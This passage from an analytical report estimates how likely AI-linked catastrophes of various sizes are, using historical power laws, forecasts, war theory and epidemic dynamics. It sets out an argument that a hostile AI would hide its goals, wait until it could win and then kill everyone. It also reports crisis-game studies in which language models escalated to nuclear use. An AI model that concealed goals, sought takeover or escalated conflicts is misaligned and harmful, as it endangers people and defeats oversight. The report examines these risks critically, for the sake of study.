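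Published exponents follow different conventions. Clauset's 1.53 is the exponent of the probability density, which describes how likely a death toll close to x is. Subtracting 1 gives the exponent of the exceedance curve, 0.53. Other researchers report the inverse of the exceedance exponent, so a reported 1.5 corresponds to an exponent of 0.67. The exponents below refer to the exceedance curve unless otherwise stated.

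### The record of wars, famines and epidemics

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. Eight famines, five wars and four epidemics each killed at least 1% of humanity in under a decade. Eleven of these 17 events have happened since 1500, or about one every 50 years.

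Among these events, the probability of a catastrophe is roughly inversely proportional to its death rate, a power law with an exponent of 1. Disasters that kill a tenth of humanity should therefore come about once in 500 years, which gives a 5% chance over 25 years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP's experts gave a similar figure, 4.2%, for a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2050. But nearly half of their figure came from AI, which Steinhardt's 5% base rate does not include. Steinhardt personally expected AI to add 10 percentage points, five times what LEAP's experts expected from AI over a similar period.

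The rule fits the record less well for smaller disasters. It predicts 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, but the record has only 0.08, which implies an exponent of about 0.6 between 0.1% and 1%. Steinhardt suggests that the records may be missing many smaller disasters, or that the true curve may be log-normal, getting steadily steeper as the toll rises.

Two studies of wars also found exponents well below 1. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) analyzed 565 conflicts since the year 1, including civil wars and mass killings by dictators. Clauset counted only battle deaths in wars between states from 1823 to 2003.

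| Study | Exponent | Share of events that reach ten times a given toll |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, disasters killing at least 1% of humanity | About 1 | 10% |
| Cirillo and Taleb, armed conflicts | 0.63 to 0.67 | 21% to 23% |
| Clauset, wars between states | 0.53 | 30% |

These differences grow large over a wide range of death tolls. With Clauset's exponent, about one in 120 events that kill at least 100,000 people would kill at least a tenth of humanity, compared with one in 8,200 with an exponent of 1.

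Four epidemics are far too few to fit a separate curve, so there is no comparable estimate for them here. But they may be the most relevant part of Steinhardt's record today. Among disasters that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, famines fell from nine in the first half of the twentieth century to one in the second, and major wars from five to one. Epidemics fell only from two to one, and COVID-19 has happened since.

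### How reliable the exponents are

The old death tolls are often little better than guesses. Historians commonly say that the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed 13 million people, but Cirillo and Taleb think the true number could be a tenth of that. Much of the evidence for the fall in population comes from tax records, which may have missed people because the rebellion left fewer officials to count them. To test whether such problems affected their results, Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts and recalculated the exponent 100,000 times. In more than 99% of the trials, the exponent stayed below 1.

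That test accounts for random gaps in the record but not for systematic bias. If historians missed small conflicts more often than large ones, the true exponent is higher than the estimate. The result also depends on what counts as one event. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports density exponents of 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars and about 2.5 for individual attacks within wars. On the exceedance curve, these become 0.5 to 0.7 and about 1.5. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who counts a year-long series of AI-run cyberattacks as one disaster should expect a heavier tail than one who counts each attack separately.

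The top of the curve is the least certain part. Clauset's power law fits only wars with more than 7,061 battle deaths, of which there were just 51. The deadliest conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data, China's Three Kingdoms war, killed about 19% of humanity, so the curve is untested beyond that point. A power law with an exponent below 1 and no upper limit would also have an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore capped the toll at the world's population. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people today, this gave an average toll of 37 million, twice the average in the historical record, so the record probably understates the danger.

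Clauset found that the record of wars is consistent with a constant risk, under which a war as deadly as the Second World War has a 43% chance of happening in any century. Some scholars argue that the long peace since 1945 shows that large wars have become less likely, but the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years before statisticians could confidently rule out luck. Cirillo, in a section of the survey *Forecasting* (2020), likewise says that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically. The risk may still have changed, since Clauset acknowledges substantial evidence of a real trend towards peace and the test is unlikely to detect a modest change.

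### Filling the gap between two forecasts

Two forecasts from LEAP's experts are enough to fix the slope of a power law. The calculation first converts each probability p into the expected number of events, which is −ln(1 − p) if events occur independently. The conversion matters most for high probabilities, because several events could happen by 2050 but the probability of at least one cannot exceed 100%. LEAP's 62% becomes 0.97 events and its 2% becomes 0.0202, a 48-fold fall.

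Over the same range, the death toll rises from 50 to about 820 million, or 16.4 million-fold. The exponent is therefore

a = ln(48) ÷ ln(16.4 million) = 3.87 ÷ 16.6 = 0.233

Since 100,000 deaths is 2,000 times 50, the expected number of events at that level is 0.97 × 2,000⁻⁰·²³³, or 0.165. The probability of at least one such event is therefore 1 − e⁻⁰·¹⁶⁵, or about 15%. The same steps give 9% for a million deaths. On this estimate, the worst AI-driven event by 2050 has a 47% chance of falling in the lower band and a 13% chance of falling in the middle band.

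An exponent of 0.23 is much lower than any of the historical estimates. It implies that one in eight AI disasters that kill 100,000 people would go on to kill a tenth of humanity, compared with one in 120 for Clauset's wars. If the probability fell from LEAP's 62% with an exponent of 0.6, similar to that for wars, the chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2050 would be about 0.005%, roughly 400 times lower than the experts' 2%. The experts may think AI disasters are unusually likely to become enormous, or they may have overestimated a very small probability.

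LEAP's forecasters may also have two kinds of disaster in mind. Suppose the probability of ordinary AI disasters falls with the death toll as a power law with an exponent of 0.6, and a separate route, such as a hostile AI seizing power, has a 2% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity. This combination fits LEAP's two forecasts as well as the single power law does, but it gives very different probabilities for the death tolls in between.

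| Deaths, by 2050 | Single power law | Ordinary disasters plus a separate 2% route |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 15% | 3% |
| 1 million | 9% | 2.2% |
| 10 million | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| A tenth of humanity | 2% | 2% |

Samotsvety, another forecasting group, put the chance of biological weapons killing more than a million people in a year at 2.2% over roughly a decade. That lies between the table's two figures for a million deaths, which come to about 4% and 1% over ten years. The estimate also covers only biological weapons, with or without AI involvement, so it doesn't settle which column is closer to the truth.

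One problem with the interpolation is that its result depends on how the experts treated LEAP's $100 billion alternative. At the $2.2 million per death that AIRO uses, $100 billion is equivalent to about 45,000 deaths. If the experts were all thinking of events that large, the exponent would be about 0.4, and the chance of harm equivalent to 100,000 deaths would be 51%. If instead they gave only a 40% chance to an event with 50 deaths, and the rest of the 62% came from expensive events that killed few people, the estimate for 100,000 deaths would fall to 11%.

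The two medians may also come from different experts, and the question about the larger event used a stricter test of causation. With the looser wording, the experts would presumably have given the larger event more than 2%, which would make the curve even flatter. So the 15% is only an illustration. If the experts treated the questions as points on one curve, LEAP's forecasts firmly imply only that the probability of 100,000 deaths lies between 2% and 62%.

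### From a tenth of humanity to everyone

Extending the same curve to extinction gives a 1.2% chance by 2050, which implies that more than half of the disasters that killed at least a tenth of humanity would kill everyone. The 2022 tournament's medians for 2100 fall much more steeply. Experts put the chance of extinction at only about a quarter of the chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity, and superforecasters put it at about a fifth. Over a tenfold rise in deaths, those ratios give exponents of 0.62 for the experts and 0.75 for the superforecasters.

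The 2050 forecasts in Hadshar's table of the tournament's results imply exponents of 0.67 for the experts and 1.4 for the superforecasters. With an exponent of 1.4, only about 4% of catastrophes would end in extinction.

A curve that steep cannot also describe small disasters. Extrapolating back from LEAP's 2% with the tournament experts' exponent of 0.62 gives about 600 AI disasters with at least 50 deaths by 2050 (roughly 25 a year), whereas LEAP's experts expected about one. No single power law therefore fits both sets of forecasts. Part of the mismatch may come from comparing different people in different years, but the curve also plausibly steepens at the highest death tolls, because the last survivors of a disaster are likely to be the hardest to reach.

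### Whether AI disasters are all or nothing

Some people who worry about AI reject smooth curves altogether. They expect a hostile AI to kill everyone or hardly anyone, which statisticians would call a bimodal distribution. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some AI system will have goals that people would stop it from pursuing if they could.
2. The system will understand this, so it will hide its goals and wait to attack until it expects to win.
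3. If it misjudges and attacks too early, people will shut it down before it kills many of them.
4. If it attacks when it is strong enough to win, it will be able to kill everyone, because a system that can defeat armies and governments can also defeat scattered survivors.
5. It will choose to kill everyone, because survivors could fight back or build a rival AI.

If all five are true, the exceedance curve falls quickly through the small disasters, stays almost flat through the middle and upper bands, and drops to zero only after extinction. But this conclusion applies only to disasters in which an AI system is trying to defeat humanity, and many AI-enabled disasters would not involve such a system. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a virus may want to kill as many people as possible, but the virus cannot plan how to reach the survivors. An error in a power grid stops doing harm when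 engineers fix it. The argument therefore gives no reason to think mid-sized disasters from misuse or accidents would be rare.

The second and third premises are weaker if there are several competing AI systems. A system that expects its developer to replace it next month might attack with only a 10% chance of success, since waiting would leave it with no chance. It might also fight other AI systems that people or rival systems were using for defence. A long fight could kill millions of people without any side winning completely. An AI could also stop at a partial takeover, for example by seizing one country's weapons and bargaining with the rest of the world.

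Steinhardt's study of extinct species is relevant to the fourth premise. Most predators do not wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey become rare. Most new diseases do not wipe out their hosts either, since a disease that kills too many hosts cannot spread. The exceptions usually have another source of food or another host. Early humans could hunt one species to extinction while living on others, and they were good at coordinating and using tools.

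An AI system that needed people to run its power stations and chip factories would be more like an ordinary predator, with a strong reason to keep many of them alive. If it had robots that could do this work, it would be more like early humans. The fourth and fifth premises are therefore more plausible if the AI attacks after the economy can run without people.

An AI that did not need people might still spare them if it cared about them slightly, perhaps because its training only partly succeeded, and if keeping them alive took few of its resources. According to one published estimate, an AI takeover would kill half of humanity on average and have a 25% chance of causing extinction. The other 75% of takeovers would then kill about a third of humanity on average, since 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33% is about 50%. Much of that harm would fall in the upper band, which should be almost empty if the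 bimodal argument is right.

Forecasters are divided. On Metaculus, the median forecast was a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity would kill at least 95%, but the middle half of forecasts ranged from 15% to 87.5%. The argument is strongest as a description of one route to disaster, and the table above treats it that way. It would justify assigning almost no probability to the middle band only if misuse, accidents and failed or partial takeovers were all very unlikely to kill 100,000 people.

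### Extrapolating from small disasters to extinction

Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risk, used a power law to argue that extinction from AI is extremely unlikely. Grilo fitted the curve to Metaculus forecasts of small AI disasters, extended it to the death of everyone on Earth, and estimated a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction will cause extinction before 2100. That is about a hundredth of the tournament superforecasters' estimate.

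Grilo thinks power laws probably overestimate the probability of extinction, because the probability of yearly death tolls from conflict, and arguably from epidemics, falls faster than a power law predicts as the tolls approach the whole population. A power law also gives some probability to 16 billion deaths, which is twice the world's population.

Grilo has also used war statistics to challenge much higher estimates. One person's answers implied a 6% chance of extinction within ten years. Using an exponent of 1.6 for wars, Grilo calculated that only 2.5% of events that reach a given toll also reach ten times that toll. The chance of losing a tenth of humanity would then have to be 239%, which is impossible. But 1.6 is almost certainly a density exponent, since it is in the middle of the range that *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* gives for whole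 wars. The exponent for this calculation should then be one lower, or 0.6, which makes the share 25%. The implied chance of losing a tenth of humanity would be 24%, which is very high but possible.

Small changes in the exponent greatly change the result of such a long extrapolation. Starting from LEAP's 62% for 50 deaths, an exponent of 0.6 gives a 0.001% chance of extinction by 2050. If exponents of 0.4 and 0.8 are equally plausible, the average chance is 0.025%, more than 20 times as high, because nearly all of it comes from the heavier tail produced by the 0.4 exponent.

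The unit of harm can matter even more. Metaculus forecasters at one point gave an 80% chance of an AI malfunction causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, and a 25% chance of one causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. The death threshold rises tenfold, which implies an exponent of 0.75 and a 0.0002% chance of extinction. The dollar threshold rises 200-fold, which implies an exponent of 0.32. If extinction costs $550 trillion, the figure at the top of Stix and colleagues' scale, the dollar exponent implies a chance of about 2%, roughly 10,000 times as high. Neither extrapolation is a serious forecast.

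Small AI disasters may be a poor guide to the risk of large ones because a hostile AI might adapt to what people do. Small wars and epidemics resemble large ones enough that we can learn something about the large ones from them. But an AI system that was waiting until it could win would cause no small disasters, so a long run of safe years would be weak evidence that it was harmless. Developers would also fix the systems that failed openly, while those that hid their goals would stay in use. Small accidents could then become rarer while the risk of a takeover stayed the same or grew.

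This objection does not show that the risk of extinction is high. Forecasters who expect a patient, hostile AI need other evidence for it, such as tests of whether AI systems conceal their abilities. Grilo's method is more reasonable for accidents that resemble past ones, and it works best when the disaster is only ten or a hundred times as deadly as those in the data. Extinction is more than 100 million times as deadly as the 50-death event in LEAP's question.

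## Limited wars

In a limited war, at least one side chooses not to fight as hard as it could. It may limit its aims, its weapons, the countries it involves or the area it fights over. Britain limited all four when it fought Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982. It tried to retake the islands but not to bring down Argentina's government. It did not use its nuclear weapons, fought without allied troops, and did not attack the Argentine mainland. About 900 people died, which puts the war in the lower band. The Korean War was also limited, because the United States fought Chinese troops for almost three years without invading China or using nuclear weapons, but the war killed more than two million people.

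The economist Thomas Schelling explained how enemies who barely communicate can still agree on limits. They settle on lines that both sides can see, such as a river, a border or the difference between conventional and nuclear weapons, and each respects the line because it expects the other to do the same. This works only if leaders control their own forces, interpret the enemy's moves correctly, have time to think and prefer a settlement to more fighting. AI could weaken any of these conditions. It could also start a war through automated responses, bad advice, fear of a rival's AI or cheap weapons.

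### Fast responses and false alarms

Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with armed drones, and each lets its software return fire without human approval. A faulty sensor on one drone reports an attack, so the drone fires. The other side's drones fire back, and within minutes both navies have lost ships. Sailors are dead and voters in both countries are angry, although nobody ordered the battle. Chin relates such accidents to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that small failures in complex, tightly connected systems can combine into disasters even when each part works as its designers intended.

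Something similar has already happened in stock markets. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push US share prices down by about 9% before they recovered most of the loss, all in roughly half an hour. The exchanges then cancelled the most extreme trades, but military losses such as a sunk ship cannot be reversed.

Escalation can be stopped if someone has time to intervene. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, and Pakistan did not fire back. A system set to respond within seconds would have left Pakistani officers no time to decide to wait. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) report that the national security experts they interviewed feared this kind of loss of decision time.

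Even when people make every decision, AI can also cause a war by giving them a wrong assessment. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five. He was right, as sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning.

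Even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because surprise attacks are rare. Suppose a system detects every real attack and raises a false alarm on only one day in 1,000. If a real attack comes once in 100,000 days, the system will give about 100 false alarms for each true one. An officer who knows this should doubt any single warning, but may not after years of seeing the system be right about everything else. The Minab strike suggests that military staff can come to trust software too much.

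### Fear of a rival's AI

A government might attack a rival's data centres or chip factories because it expects the rival to become much stronger. The political scientist James Fearon showed in 1995 that this can happen even when both sides are rational, agree about the facts and would be better off with a deal. He called it a commitment problem, because the side getting stronger cannot bind itself to keep its promises.

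Suppose countries A and B divide something worth 100 points a year for two years, such as the income from a disputed sea. If they fight this year, the winner takes everything for both years and each side loses 20 points in the fighting. A has a 70% chance of winning, so war is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 points to A and 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40 to B. A peaceful split of 130 to 70 would be better for both, since it saves the 40 points that fighting would waste.

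However, B can give A at most 100 points this year, so it would have to give A the other 30 next year. By then, B's AI programme will have cut A's chance of winning a war to 10%. Fighting over the second year's 100 points would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 to A, so A could not credibly threaten war, and B would have no reason to give up the 30 points. A foresees this and attacks now, because 120 points from war is more than the 100 it can count on from peace. Even if B were willing to give A half of those 30 points next year, A would still do better by attacking.

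The result depends on how far the balance of power shifts. The table assumes that B gives A all 100 points this year and as little as possible next year.

| A's chance of winning next year | Value of peace to A | Value of war now to A | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 + 40 = 140 | 120 | Peace |
| 40% | 100 + 20 = 120 | 120 | Either |
| 10% | 100 + 0 = 100 | 120 | War |

A deal is therefore possible when the decline is slow, but may not be when it is sudden. Uncertainty about B's AI programme also makes war less likely. If A thinks the programme might fail and leave the balance at 70%, attacking is worthwhile only if A puts the chance of success above 60%.

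Such an attack might be meant as a limited war, intended only to delay the rival. The usual precedent is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, which did not lead to a war between the two countries. A strike on chip supply would be harder to contain, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and the United States and China could already go to war over the island.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

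In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that the threat of such strikes could keep the peace. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. According to Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the argument starts from the claim that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would let the first country to build it dominate the world. Rivals would be in danger whether that country controlled its AI or lost control of it. They would therefore sabotage the project, first by secretly spoiling training runs and if necessary by bombing data centres. If every government expected this, none would try to build superintelligence alone.

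In the example, MAIM is supposed to stop B from starting the programme that would make A attack. Whether it can depends on what A can see and destroy.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's supporters admit, since satellites cannot photograph a new training method. In his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that governments have no obvious threshold for deciding when to strike, and that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before its rivals noticed might also be able to block their attack.

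According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects become very hard to hack or sabotage, governments would have only missile attacks left to threaten, which would be dangerously unstable. Mazarr likewise expects a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side examining the other's research for signs that it is time to strike. He argues that neither side gained by striking first in the Cold War because the other could still retaliate, whereas MAIM requires governments to strike first.

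Mazarr's objections are compatible if leaders disagree about whether the threat is real. For example, B might ignore a warning that A meant, or A might overestimate what its bombers could achieve. Without such disagreement, the objections seem to conflict, since a threat that nobody believes should not put anyone on a hair trigger.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics of MAIM that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn those threats into stable deterrence. If this is right, critics cannot defeat the case for MAIM by showing that it is dangerous, because the alternative would be the same threats with fewer rules. They would need to show that governments could avoid making the threats at all.

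Mazarr tries to do so by arguing that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so no single moment will justify a war. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that they also improve their intelligence gathering, keep up in AI research and make their societies harder to damage. His scenario corresponds to the table's top row, where A's position worsens slowly enough for a deal.

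Uneven progress could still produce a sudden shift if it came first in a field that nuclear deterrence depends on. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, which would fit a century of progress into the following decade. Nuclear-armed submarines deter attacks because they are hard to find. A country that expected its submarines to become easy to find soon might feel it had to act, even if its rival's AI was unimpressive at everything else.

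### Cheap weapons

Autonomous weapons could make war more likely. A government that sends drones instead of soldiers risks fewer deaths among its troops and less anger at home, so it may start fights it would otherwise avoid. Some of the experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed worried that AI would make going to war less politically damaging and make "riskless warfare" seem normal.

The example of A and B shows why the losses from war matter. Suppose they have 100 points to divide in a single year, and A has a 70% chance of winning a war. If each side would lose 20 points by fighting, A will accept any share above 50 and B any share above 10, so many deals are possible. If both are overconfident, and A puts its chance of winning at 80% while B puts its own at 40%, A demands 60 points and B demands 20. A deal is still possible. But if cheap weapons reduce each side's loss to 5 points, the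 same overconfident countries demand 75 and 35. These demands total 110 points, more than there are to divide, so the countries fight. Cheap weapons therefore make errors of judgement more dangerous, including errors that come from AI advice.

On the other hand, a country can forgive the loss of a machine more easily than the loss of a crew. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Drones also do not prevent heavy losses in long wars. Russia and Ukraine have used them in enormous numbers and have still suffered hundreds of thousands of casualties.

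### Language models in crisis games

Researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises, either as a country's leaders or as their advisers. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early and widely cited example. It simulated 14 days of interaction between eight imaginary countries, all run by copies of the same model. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, now long out of date, and ran each one ten times in each of three scenarios.

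All five models escalated at the start, and all built up their armed forces, even when the game began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the training that makes models helpful and safe used them in about 7% of its actions, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2% of its actions in the peaceful scenario, which averaged more than one nuclear action per run because the eight countries together took hundreds of actions.

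In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave newer models a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent.

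At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had picked a less extreme nuclear option and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. The models were reluctant to start an all-out nuclear war, whereas human leaders since 1945 have been reluctant to use nuclear weapons at all.

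GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, a safety test that used only open-ended games would have made the model look more peaceful than it was in the timed games.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got very different results in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which used single questions. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, and varied the country and the wording to produce about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended threatening nuclear force much more often,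 from 8% to 22% of the time depending on the model.

Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because players in Payne's games had many chances to use nuclear weapons. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the two players some 31 chances between them. If each chance carried a 2% risk, a little under half of the games would go nuclear. The rest of the gap must come from other features of the games. Payne's players had opponents who escalated too, they could win or lose, and they were sometimes told that an opportunity might not come again.

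The models in the benchmark were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, with the options in random order, and got the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or attack more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%), though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

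### Models compared with people

A high rate of escalation means little unless we know what people would do in the same game. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts and had them play, in 48 teams, through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. In the second half of the game, an AI-enabled American weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The researchers then had three GPT models simulate teams playing the same game.

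GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The experts were often aggressive too. Expert teams that acted aggressively in the first half did so again in the second 94% of the time, compared with 98% to 100% for the models. Expert teams that began by calming the situation turned aggressive 65% of the time, compared with 73% to 86% for the models. The models were worse at representing differences between people, since describing every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the team did.

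Newer models do not obviously behave more like people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with business students, who are not experts, in four simulations, including a US–China trade war and a dispute over Greenland. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched 17% to 33% of the time. Both the students and the models chose harsher actions as the simulations went on.

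### What the games can show

These games can prove that a behaviour is possible. Payne's experiment, for example, showed that a model that seems restrained may not stay restrained under a deadline. Researchers can also use the games to learn what changes the behaviour, because they can rerun a simulated crisis with one detail altered, which they cannot do with a real one. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) recommends such experiments for testing intuitions and generating hypotheses, alongside historical research and experiments on people.

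The games cannot give the probability of a real war. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model is more likely to influence a war by summarising intelligence or drafting options for a tired official. Researchers could study this directly by comparing the decisions of expert teams given an AI adviser with those of teams given none. None of the five experiments did so.

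Reassuring results would be no easier to interpret. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no method can currently verify that an advanced model will avoid catastrophic escalation in military use. A model that did not escalate in 10,000 games might still escalate in a crisis unlike any of them.

### Forecasts of war

The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* surveyed 447 experts from 72 countries in late 2025 about the following decade. 70% expect China to try to take Taiwan by force, more than 40% expect another world war, and 78% expect no use of nuclear weapons. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities. The share expecting a world war would jump from 0% to 100% if every expert's estimate of its probability rose from 45% to 55%. The answers can also change quickly, since only 52% had expected no nuclear use a year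 earlier.

Probabilities for similar events are lower. For example, Samotsvety used Metaculus forecasts of about 10% each for a US–China war and a Russia–NATO war. In 2022, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked a team of Metaculus's most accurate forecasters about events before 2028. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports that they gave a 19% chance of an air or naval incident between the United States and China with military casualties, and a 27% chance that Chinese troops would enter foreign or contested territory and fight there, with at least five deaths.

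Past wars provide a check on these numbers. Clauset's data include 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. That is roughly one war every two years, and at that rate the chance of a decade without a new one is less than 1%. Most of those wars involved neither nuclear weapons nor two great powers. Nuclear-armed states have openly fought only one war of that size against each other, between India and Pakistan in 1999. One war in the 77 years since a second country acquired the bomb implies about a 12% chance per decade, although a rate based on a single event is very uncertain.

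| Event | Period | Figure | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| World war | By 2036 | More than 40% | Share of experts who expect it |
| US–China war | By 2035 | About 10% | Probability |
| Russia–NATO war | By 2035 | About 10% | Probability |
| Any new war between states | Ten years | More than 99% | Base rate |
| War between nuclear-armed states | Ten years | About 12% | Base rate |
| War as deadly as the Second World War | Ten years | About 5% | Base rate |

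The last row is converted from Clauset's 43% chance per century. Metaculus forecasters gave each of two pairs of countries nearly the same chance of war as the historical rate implies for all nuclear-armed pairs together. They may be right, given the tension over Taiwan and Ukraine, but their forecasts do not show how much of the extra risk, if any, comes from AI.

### War by 2035, and war that AI made more likely

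Suppose three forecasters all give a war between the United States and China by 2035 a 10% chance. One thinks AI adds one percentage point to that risk, another thinks it adds five, and the third thinks it removes two because it helps leaders avoid mistakes. All three would get the same score on a question about whether war occurs by 2035, whatever happens. A war would not settle their disagreement about AI either, since both armies would use AI in any case.

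A better approach is to ask about the steps that lead from AI to war. Forecasters could estimate the chance that an autonomous weapon kills another country's soldiers without a human order by 2030, or that a government attacks a data centre to slow a rival's AI. They could then estimate the chance of war with and without each event, bearing in mind that governments close to war are more likely to take such steps.

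Wehsener and colleagues asked about one such step, the use of neural networks in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The median forecast for use by 2028 was 20% for the United States and 15% for China, but the question counted only uses that became public by 2038. One forecaster gave China a 70% chance of adopting the technology and the United States 60%, but thought China's use was much less likely to be discovered. Multiplying by the chance of discovery reversed the order, giving 10.5% for China and 21% for the United States.

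### Whether AI could prevent wars

Better information has calmed rivals before. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. Photographs from the first spy satellites showed by 1961 that it had only a few. AI could examine far more images than people can and identify an alarming troop movement as an exercise sooner. Some of Wehsener and colleagues' forecasters thought that better tracking would let American and Chinese forces keep a safer distance from each other. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that governments could use simulations to look for ways to avoid accidental escalation.

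These benefits apply mainly to wars that start by mistake. If AI corrected the overconfidence of A and B in the cheap-weapons example, they could reach a deal even if each would lose only 5 points by fighting. In a preventive war, however, A attacks because it fears a real change in power, and better information about that change could make war more likely. Suppose attacking is worthwhile for A only if B's AI programme has at least a 60% chance of success. A thinks the chance is 50%, so it waits. If A had perfect intelligence about whether the programme would succeed, it would attack in the half of cases where success was certain.

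Verification can help where intelligence alone does not, because it lets B make a promise that A can check. If B agreed to keep its programme below a certain size, and inspectors could confirm that it had, A would have less to fear. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity and cooling. Software improvements are much harder to detect, however, and A could use the inspectors' list of data centres to choose targets for an attack.

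AI is therefore most likely to prevent a war when the crisis rests on a misunderstanding and leaders have time to check its output. Nobody has estimated how many wars it might prevent this way, so the forecasts cannot yet show whether AI makes war more or less likely overall.

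## Epidemics, cyberattacks and infrastructure failures

Epidemics and computer failures can start much smaller than wars. One infected traveller can carry a disease to a new continent, and one faulty software update can ground airlines and disrupt hospitals around the world within hours. AI could cause more such crises by helping people who want to do harm, or by making mistakes in systems that many people depend on. The harm depends heavily on how far a crisis spreads before anyone stops it.

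### What determines the size of an epidemic

Epidemiologists measure how easily a disease spreads by its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With a reproduction number of 2, no immunity and no response, a disease would eventually infect about 80% of the population. Isolating patients, closing schools and vaccinating people lower the number. To stop this disease, these measures would have to prevent more than half of infections.

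Delaying countermeasures against a growing epidemic greatly increases the death toll. In a simple example, each infected person infects two others after five days, and the disease kills 2% of the people it infects. Countermeasures eventually cut the reproduction number from 2 to 0.8, and the outbreak fades.

| Countermeasures begin after | Total infections | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 6,100 | 120 |
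| 75 days | 197,000 | 3,900 |
| 100 days | 6.3 million | 126,000 |

Every 25 days of delay multiplies the death toll by 32, so the same disease falls in the lower band if authorities act after 75 days and in the middle band if they act after 100.

Exponential growth may help to explain why epidemics have heavy tails. If deaths doubled every five days and authorities had a 30% chance of controlling the outbreak in each five-day period, the chance of reaching a given death toll would fall by 30% each time the toll doubled. Death tolls would then follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.5, close to Clauset's estimate for wars.

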